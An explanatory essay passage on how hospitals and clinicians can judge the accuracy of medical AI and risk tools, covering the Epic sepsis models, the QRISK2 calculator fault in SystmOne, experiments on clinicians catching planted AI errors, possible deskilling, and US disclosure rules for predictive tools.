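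An alert can also prompt the care that makes it count as correct. A doctor who sees a high score may order a culture and start antibiotics, which are two of the Sepsis-3 requirements. If the patient's organ function is poor for some other reason, the patient can then count as a case of sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues, who collected their data while the alerts were live, say that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They have some evidence that the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not rise significantly after the new model was introduced, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. Hiding the scores from staff would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

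The two effects work in opposite directions, so a hospital can't assume that its real accuracy is somewhat better or worse than its records suggest.

### Predictions that help to bring themselves about

The record is most misleading when a prediction leads doctors to withhold a treatment that would have helped. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these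 are the patients the treatment would have helped.

The table below gives invented numbers for this example. Everyone gets radiotherapy before the hospital adopts the model, and only patients with slow-growing tumours get it afterwards.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive at six months with radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Alive at six months without it | 60 | 20 |
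| Alive at six months before the model | 60 | 40 |
| Alive at six months after the model | 60 | 20 |

Because of the model, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUROC here is the chance that a survivor had a better predicted outcome than a patient who died, counting ties as half. The doctors would also see more of the patients with poor predicted outcomes die, as the model had led them to expect.

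Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful to a group if that group does worse than under the old policy. They consider a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy that treated everyone alike. In this setting, they prove that the model is bound to be self-fulfilling if doctors treat the patients with good predictions and the treatment harms neither group. If doctors instead treat the patients at highest risk, as they do after a sepsis alert, the same guarantee holds only if the treatment makes every group worse. The danger is therefore greatest with tools that help to ration or withhold care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention existing scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment, but they do not show that those scores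 have done harm.

A check of calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, would have revealed a problem in the example. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survived. But calibration also changes when a tool helps patients. If doctors give statins to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people should have one than the model predicted. The paper also argues that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it has not changed any outcomes. To find out whether a change in outcomes is an improvement, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without the tool.

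### Subgroups and old versions

A good overall record may contain very little evidence about a particular kind of patient. If 15 of a clinician's 300 uses without a noticed error involved people with cancer, the upper bound on the error rate for those people is 18%, even if she would have noticed every error.

Clinicians have some reason to look at cancer patients separately. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that the first Epic model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with multiple conditions and more oncology patients. This finding comes from comparing several hospitals, so it doesn't prove that the model's scores were less accurate for cancer patients.

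An overall record can look good because it measures the wrong thing. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, describes an algorithm for allocating extra care that systematically underestimated Black patients' health needs because it used costs to predict them. Checking its cost predictions against later bills would not have revealed the underestimation, since the bills reflected the same inequities.

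A record can also come from a different tool or a different time. Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, reported that Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hospitals were still using that version a decade later. A hospital that replaced it with the second version got a different kind of model, so its years of experience with sepsis alerts were mostly with the old one.

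### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released that first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. About three years later, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It covered 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the threshold the researchers used, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

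The figures suggest why a clinician could have worked with this model for years without realising how much it missed. A doctor who took the absence of an alert to mean no sepsis would have been right in almost 95% of the 31,484 hospitalisations without one. But more than 93% of all hospitalisations were free of sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowered the chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%.

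The correct alerts would have been reassuring too. The model caught 843 cases, but in 660 of them the patient received timely antibiotics under ordinary care. An alert might have prompted earlier treatment in only the other 183. An alert adds little when a doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis, but to that doctor it looks like confirmation that the model works.

The false alarms were easy to see, since about 88% of alerts were for patients who did not develop sepsis. But staff expect false alarms and may put up with them if they believe the system catches most cases. Nothing on the screen would have shown them that this model caught a third of sepsis cases.

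Epic had reported much better figures, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains the difference in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In effect, the developers had trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and its onset. However, hospitals buy such a model to alert doctors to sepsis before they recognise it, and only the Michigan analysis tested whether it could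 do that.

Michigan was only one hospital system, and the model's performance varied between hospitals. Its AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2021, the news site Fierce Healthcare noted that some hospitals had reported success with the model. Those hospitals may have been right about their own patients, but staff at a hospital near the bottom of the range could have had much the same everyday experience, with many false alarms, some correct alerts and few visible misses.

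Epic released the second version in 2022 and let hospitals tune it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems in a 2026 study. The new one did better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new model's flags were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's. Epic responded to a later meta-analysis of its prediction tools by saying that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, the journalist Anuja Vaidya reported. That is a reasonable defence of the current model, but it doesn't apply to the original, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025, by Epic's count.

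### QRISK2 in SystmOne

In the second history, a correct formula received the wrong data. QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Doctors and academics developed it from the records of British general practitioners (GPs), who use it to decide whom to offer statins. It is a conventional statistical score, but like an AI risk score, it appears to the GP as a number on a screen. The company TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its record system for GPs.

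Some of the faults in that calculator dated from 2009. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported that TPP had left out some clinical codes and made mistakes translating QRISK2's codes into SystmOne's. The program could therefore miss or misread part of a patient's history when it filled in the calculator from the record. The errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices.

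GPs had little chance of noticing the fault from what happened to their patients. The score predicts events over ten years, and the fault came to light after seven, so nobody who received a wrong score had yet reached the end of the period it covered. Even after ten years, one patient's outcome could not have shown that the score was wrong. In a letter to practices, published as *In full*, David Geddes of NHS England said that tests suggested the average gap between the original and recalculated scores was relatively small. The wrong scores would mostly have looked plausible. An average practice had about 100 affected patients, or perhaps 14 for each year of the fault.

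They could not have learned of the fault from published research either. Collins and Altman (2010), in *An independent and external validation of QRISK2 cardiovascular disease risk score*, tested the algorithm on patients from 365 practices while the SystmOne calculator was already faulty. Even a favourable test of the algorithm does not show that every program feeding data into it works correctly.

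GPs could have found the fault by checking the built-in calculator's score against a second calculation. According to Geddes's letter, the scores were unaffected if a clinician cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand, and the online version of QRISK2 worked properly. For a patient with one of the misread codes, the two scores would have differed, and a GP could have seen this within minutes, without waiting to learn whether the patient had a heart attack. But busy GPs had no particular reason to try this, since the built-in calculator was meant to save them typing.

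According to the letter, TPP identified the errors in April 2016. *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that GP leaders told the magazine Pulse that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months before that. TPP's first notice covered only scores since October 2015, but the company later said that some problems went back to 2009. It disabled the calculator in May, at the direction of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). One GP representative, William Beeby, told Pulse, "It's the tool we've been told to use." A doctor in that position can easily give more weight to an official recommendation than to a vague warning on the screen.

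MHRA (2016) judged that the overall risk to patients was low, and TPP said most of the errors were too small to change anyone's treatment. A small error matters when it moves a patient across a treatment threshold. Before 2014, the threshold for offering statins in English guidelines was a ten-year risk of 20%. From 2014, the guidelines recommended offering them above 10% if lifestyle changes had not been enough. The letter gave the highest priority to people who were not taking statins and whose old score was below 20% but whose new score was 20% or more.

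Doctors could no longer determine the correct untreated score for some patients. A person might have started statins because of a score above 10% and now have a recalculated score below 10%, either because the old score was wrong or because the statin had lowered their cholesterol. In the letter, Geddes advised doctors to admit that they did not know what the untreated score would have been, and to let the patient choose between continuing the drug and a trial without it.

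By 9 June 2016 the MHRA had confirmed that the problem was fixed. TPP had made new code mappings with help from the regulator and the national health data centre, and had retested the calculator. An undated support page from Ardens, which makes resources for GP software, still lists the built-in SystmOne calculator as an option for QRISK2. For QRISK3, the newer score, it links to an online calculator, with a warning about mistakes in entering risk factors by hand. Manual entry avoids the kind of fault that SystmOne had, but it gives the GP more opportunities to make mistakes.

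### When a long record is good evidence

A long record without noticed errors is good evidence that a tool is accurate if errors would have shown up in it. Surgical risk scores come close to meeting this condition when a hospital records every death and complication, whatever the score was. If several thousand predictions agree with those records, the hospital has substantial evidence that the score is accurate, though surgeons may have changed some outcomes by acting on it. The evidence would be much weaker if the hospital knew only that no surgeon had complained about the score after the same number of operations.

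The record also has to cover the current version of the tool, including its current connection to the hospital's data, and patients like the one the clinician is seeing. For missed diagnoses, the relevant number is how many patients had the disease, not how many the tool assessed.

Careful checking can make up for a short record. If a doctor compares 60 AI notes with recordings of the visits, using a method that would reveal any error, and finds none, the upper bound on the error rate is 5%. If she normally noticed only a tenth of the errors, she would need 600 notes with no noticed errors to reach the same bound, and she would have to know what fraction she noticed.

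A record with a few known errors can therefore be better evidence than one with none, even though the errors may make the scribe look worse. If someone thoroughly checks 300 notes from one scribe and finds three errors, the estimated error rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 2.6%. If nobody notices an error in 300 notes from another scribe, but each error had only a 10% chance of being noticed, the upper bound is 10%.

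## How often clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers can estimate d, the share of errors that clinicians notice, by giving them outputs known to be wrong and counting how many they recognise as wrong. Few experiments do this. Most compare clinicians' accuracy when the output is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. This is easier to measure, but the results are harder to interpret.

### Hallucinations in generated text

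The most direct estimate comes from a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the physician Sam Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, junior clinicians in simulated encounters reviewed medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher.

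If users of an AI tool noticed 15.8% of its errors, 300 uses without a noticed error would put the upper bound on its error rate at about 6.3%, compared with 1% if they noticed every error. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 1,900 such uses. But 15.8% is an average for one group of clinicians and one set of errors, and Ashoo cautions against applying it to experienced physicians.

The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment did better, rejecting half of the wrong recommendations. Their task was probably easier, because they judged one recommendation at a time and soon learned that this AI was often wrong. A doctor reading a page of generated text has to find a false sentence among many true ones, usually without knowing whether there is one.

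How easily a doctor catches a false statement may also depend on whether it is in the AI's answer or its explanation. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of 142 trainee general practitioners, distinguished three kinds of hallucination: a correct answer with a flawed explanation, a wrong answer with a false explanation, and a wrong answer with a correct explanation. A doctor who agrees with the answer may not read the explanation closely enough to catch the first kind. She could catch the third without outside knowledge by noticing that the explanation doesn't support the answer.

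### Wrong advice and diagnostic accuracy

Qazi and colleagues enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan in a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which later appeared in *NEJM AI*. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

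Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

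Every participant in the trial had AI training, so the trial does not support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference. It does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to AI errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested whether nudges would help. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians often followed deliberately misleading advice and almost never detected the manipulation.

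### Why an accuracy loss is not a noticing probability

Only three of the trial's six cases contained errors, so the average over all six understates their effect. If the physicians did as well on the three clean cases as the other group did, they got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the flawed ones (the average of 90.5% and 61.7% is 76.1%). The trial therefore doesn't show that physicians missed about 14% of the errors, or that they caught 76%.

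The 62% also isn't the probability that a physician notices an error. Using ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors. A physician who never reads a wrong recommendation can't notice the error, but may still make the right diagnosis. A physician can also recognise that the advice is wrong and then choose another wrong diagnosis.

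Suppose 70% of the physicians in the trial read every recommendation and the rest read none. Suppose also that those who rejected wrong advice did as well as they would have alone, and those who accepted it got the diagnosis wrong. Under these assumptions, calculating the share of wrong recommendations that readers rejected requires knowing how often physicians would have been right without AI, which the trial did not measure.

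| Correct diagnoses without AI (assumed) | Wrong recommendations that readers rejected |
|---|---|
| 90% | 55% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 62% | nearly all |

The same result could therefore mean that physicians accepted almost half of the wrong recommendations they read, or that they accepted hardly any and the cases were difficult. If they accepted hardly any, the group with flawed advice did worse mainly because it lacked the correct advice that helped the other group.

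### Wrong information or deference to a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. The design supports their reading, because the trial compared wrong advice from ChatGPT with correct advice from ChatGPT. It therefore can't show whether physicians defer to AI in particular. To test that, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. If that group had done just as badly, "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the result.

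*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fills one of the gaps with a trial of 111 novice medical students that included a group given no explanation. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. Wrong advice can therefore do harm beyond the loss of good advice. But no group received the same misleading explanations attributed to a human, so this trial doesn't settle the point raised by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu either.

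Their reply seems right about the cause, and the cause affects which remedy to choose. If physicians are just as vulnerable to a wrong textbook, telling them to be suspicious of AI will probably do less good than giving them a quick way to check the facts. The reply is less reassuring for a hospital that relies on physicians to filter AI outputs. The hospital needs to know how many wrong recommendations get past them, and that number is the same whether or not wrong textbooks would get past them too.

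### Missed tumours and false marks

A radiologist has a different task, because the evidence is on the screen next to the AI's output. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they read the same images with a commercial AI tool from Lunit, which marks regions it scores at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the images so that the tool would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14, put false marks on 14 without cancer, and was right about the other 32.

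The median reader caught 71% of the cancers that the tool would miss when working without AI, but only 39% when using the tool. The 39% is closer to the probability that a clinician notices an AI error than anything in the ChatGPT trial, because a reader who recalls a woman the tool hasn't marked has in effect overruled it. Even without AI, readers missed 29% of these cancers, and being more sceptical of the tool would not have helped them see those. With the tool, they missed a little under half of the cancers they could find alone.

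On the 14 normal mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, readers made fewer false recalls with the AI than without it, and their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The low scores the AI gave some of its marks may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI.

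Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the radiologists handled false marks well. That is generous, because at a specificity of 39%, they still wanted to recall about six in ten of these healthy women. It's fairer to say that the AI made confusing images somewhat less confusing.

Both changes were towards fewer recalls. Since everyone read without AI first, some of the effect could come from readers being more reluctant to recall anyone the second time. The eye tracking is some evidence against this, because the readers' gaze changed only on images where the AI was wrong. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. That difference is small and can't by itself explain why a reader missed a tumour. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study, with one vendor's software and readers who had little experience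 of using AI.

Other studies have found that AI helps radiologists. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* notes that a week after publishing the Nottingham group's results, the journal *Radiology* published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

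These results are compatible. Suppose the tool marks 90 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone would find 73 of those 90 and 7 of the other 10. With the tool, she might find 86 of the marked cancers and only 4 of the unmarked ones. Her total rises from 80 to 90, although she has become much worse at catching the tool's misses. Looking mainly where the tool points helps her find marked cancers efficiently, but it can also make her overlook unmarked ones. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore find a real benefit without providing any information about d.

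Experience gives clinicians some protection against AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

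### Physicians who resisted wrong advice

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which found that wrong AI diagnoses of skin conditions misled lay people but not primary care physicians.

In one study, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image model suggested an answer for each one and was wrong on two. Some participants saw only the suggestion and the model's confidence in it, while others also got a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanations but did not choose the diagnosis.

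With the written explanation, lay people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the suggestion alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The fluent explanation therefore made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong.

The 153 physicians had a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, and its wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them. Xu's explanation, quoted by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

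The study also included 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians and deferred to the AI more. This comparison is useful because the lay people's task was so different from the physicians' that comparing those two groups directly would show little. The researchers' account is plausible and fits the pattern among Dratsch's radiologists.

But the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence that they noticed the AI's errors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), a preprint, reports that without AI their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore have lowered their accuracy by about 11 points at most, and by less if the AI's errors were on unusually difficult images. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have had the same score. The result does suggest that physicians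 who knew the answer generally kept it, but it can't show what happened in the great majority of cases, where they didn't know it.

The physicians also rejected much of the AI's good advice. With its help, their first diagnosis was correct about a third of the time, far below the AI's 79%. Some of their resistance to wrong suggestions may therefore reflect a general reluctance to change their minds rather than an ability to tell when the AI is wrong.

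A related problem is that the study's measure of deference also picks up weak dermatology skills. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. Each physician saw only two or three images with a wrong suggestion. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of those images would get all of them wrong about 70% to 78% of the time, and would count as deferential. This overlap may partly explain why the participants who seemed most deferential also did worst on their own.

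The study shows that expertise can limit the damage from wrong advice. Zewe goes further than the data when he writes that clinicians caught the AI's errors, because nobody asked the physicians which suggestions they thought were wrong.

Physicians were also 19 percentage points more likely to be classed as deferential if they saw the AI's diagnosis and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis than if they answered first. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. The preprint presents these results as clear evidence for letting the clinician decide first, but the published abstract says only that showing the AI's answer first may lead to stronger bias, which seems the better reading.

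### Why better tools make errors harder to catch

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of its outputs and its users notice half of the errors. In 1,000 outputs, they notice 50 errors and miss 50. Their hospital then buys a better tool that is wrong only 1% of the time. Its users grow less watchful and notice only a tenth of its errors, so in 1,000 outputs they notice one and miss nine.

Patients are safer with the better tool in this example, but its users notice an error only once in 1,000 outputs, down from one in 20, and are less likely to catch any given error. The gain depends on how good they were at catching errors before. If they had caught 95% of the first tool's errors, they would have missed only five per 1,000 outputs, and switching to the better tool would have raised that number to nine.

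People are likely to become less watchful when AI errors are rare. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cites general automation research showing that people monitor a system less well when it is highly reliable. Similarly, Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that radiologists miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes rarer. In the North American screening population he described, about 0.4% of women have breast cancer. If an AI tool missed a tenth of those cancers, a radiologist would come across one of its misses about once in 2,500 mammograms, compared with about one in four in the Nottingham experiment.

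Hall quotes an editorial on that experiment by Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, who warns that even experienced radiologists used to an AI performing well might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. The update could make errors common again while users still behave as if they were rare.

Experiments can hardly measure this decline in vigilance. At an error rate of 1%, a participant would have to judge about 100 outputs to see one error. Researchers therefore plant many errors in a short session, which removes the conditions that would make a clinician stop looking for errors.

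### Loss of independent skill

A clinician can catch an AI's miss only if she could have found the problem herself. If she loses that ability by relying on the tool, she will catch a smaller share of its misses, even if she is as careful as ever.

The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Zhou (2025) reviews in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the video. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

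This was an observational study, so the tool may not have caused the fall. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two patient groups in the proportion of women and the use of sedation, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain. It is also unclear how the centres selected all of the later patients for examination without AI. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking at the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also barely changed, and the fall in the average number of all adenomas could be due to chance.

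Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to mark something, and looked less actively when it was off. Zhou cites an earlier study in which people's eyes moved less across the colonoscopy video when an AI was marking polyps. Lost attention should be easier to recover than lost skill, but either way the doctor would miss what the tool misses.

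Other researchers have read the evidence on colonoscopy differently. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's results as reassuring. Doctors could in principle learn from the tool, since seeing it mark flat, faint polyps they would have missed may teach them to recognise such polyps. Loss of skill is a reasonable concern, but at present only one suggestive study supports it, and it is not an established effect of medical AI.

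Generated notes may also weaken the memory clinicians need to check them. People tend to remember information better when they have produced it themselves, so AHRQ suggests that clinicians who rely on AI scribes may recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes. A doctor who reviews the draft at the end of the day has mainly her memory of the visit to compare it with, so if she remembers less, she is less likely to notice what the draft leaves out.

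### From planted errors to daily practice

These experiments probably overstate d in some respects. The AI was wrong in half of the cases for one of Qazi's groups, in 28 of 60 mammograms for the Nottingham readers and in about a fifth of the skin images. Participants who see that many errors have reason to become suspicious, and they usually know they are in a study. Qazi's physicians also had an average of 12.5 uninterrupted minutes per case.

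In other respects, the experiments may understate how often clinicians catch AI errors. A physician with a written case can't examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague, and any of these might reveal that the AI is wrong. Participants may also try less hard than they would on the ward, because mistakes in a simulation hurt nobody. Detection did not improve when the stakes were higher, but this is only weak evidence that real stakes wouldn't help, because those stakes were fictional too.

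Planted errors may also differ in kind from the errors that AI makes in practice. Researchers usually insert a false statement or a wrong diagnosis, because they can then check whether the participant accepted it. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, omissions such as failing to recommend an important test accounted for 76.6% of the severely harmful mistakes found across the evaluated models. The best guide to how often clinicians notice omissions is the Nottingham experiment, in which the AI failed to mark some cancers and readers missed most of those cancers too.

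The text experiments used older models, and results from GPT-4o don't measure how often a current model is wrong. The ChatGPT trial depends less on the model because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A physician who accepts a false statement from GPT-4o would probably accept it from a newer model that writes at least as well. The 15.8% detection rate could change more with a newer model, because GPT-4o produced the hallucinations in that experiment. If newer models no longer make the obvious mistakes, the remaining errors may be harder to detect.

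A clinician can still use these results to choose values of d for her own calculations. For false statements in generated text, 0.16 and 0.5 are reasonable values to try. For tumours that an AI fails to mark, 0.4 fits the Nottingham readers, but they were specialists looking at a set of images with many cancers, so a lower value would be safer for ordinary screening.

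## Checking a tool before it is used

Clinicians catch only some of a tool's errors, so a hospital has good reason to find out how often the tool is wrong before anyone relies on it. The hospital can start by reading what the maker has disclosed, which takes a few hours and is sometimes enough to rule the tool out. If the tool still looks suitable, the hospital can run it on its own patients for a while and hide the outputs from the staff who treat them.

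### What to look for in the documents

The table lists seven things a reader should look for and what each gap leaves open.

| Item | What the reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Whether the maker meant the tool for this decision and this kind of patient |
| Training population and dates | Whether local patients, equipment and treatments resemble those the model learned from |
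| Definition of the outcome | What the output predicts |
| Alert threshold | How many cases the tool will miss and how many false alarms it will raise |
| External validation | Whether the tool stays accurate in places that did not supply its training data |
| Results by subgroup | Whether a good average hides poor results for some patients |
| Version | Whether the published evidence is about the tool now on offer |

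The statement of intended use should include the uses the maker advises against. Epic, for example, advises against scoring newly arrived patients who have no blood count. A doctor who hasn't read this may be reassured by a low score based on little data.

Readers can easily skip the definition of a tool's outcome, because the tool's name seems to make it obvious. The developers of the first Epic sepsis model, for instance, defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened. A reader who knew this could have asked whether the alerts would come early enough to be useful.

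A maker may also quote an AUROC without a threshold, but a hospital can't use an AUROC to work out how many alerts its nurses will get each day.

It matters who ran an external validation and what they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 commercial AI devices that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked, and another eight had only one validation study. Of the 131 studies found, only 50 were independent of the manufacturer, and only 35 reported which version of the model they had tested. In 29 studies, the researchers had no reference standard other than human readers, so they could not tell which was wrong when the device and a reader disagreed.

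A manufacturer's study can be sound, but a buyer should give more weight to an independent study of similar quality, because the manufacturer chooses which hospitals to test and which results to publish.

### What makers have to disclose

If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised a tool as a medical device, clinicians can start with the agency's public summary. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, describe these summaries as among the few regulatory texts that hospitals can routinely get. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a summary can contain a lot of technical detail but give outsiders little help in judging a device.

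A review of the summaries for 691 devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), offers some support for this. The summaries gave no study design for 323 devices, no training sample size for 385 and no demographic information for 660. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three had reported patient outcomes.

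Recent devices do only a little better. The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Only 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity. About one in six included a plan, agreed with the FDA, for how the maker may change the model after authorisation. Without one, a buyer knows less about how the next version might differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

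If a figure is missing from the summary, the maker may still have it and the FDA may have seen it, so a hospital should ask for it before concluding that nobody did the test.

Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of federally certified electronic record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. These cover most of what a reader needs from the table above. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information must be in plain language and available to the software's users, on the screen or through a link.

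According to guidance from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, the rule covers any predictive tool that the developer supplies as part of a certified product, even if another company built it. The rule may therefore not cover a tool that a hospital buys elsewhere and connects itself. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urges clinicians to tell their leaders and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

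In October 2026, however, ONC published a rule, HTI-5, that ends the duty to provide source attributes on 28 December 2026. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that one of ONC's reasons was that developers had seen little engagement from clinical users.

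Few doctors on a night shift will open a list of 31 items, but one pharmacist or informatics lead who reads it can advise a whole hospital, so low use is a weak reason to drop it. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other commenters objected that hospitals and clinicians would now have to vet the tools themselves. ONC has said that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

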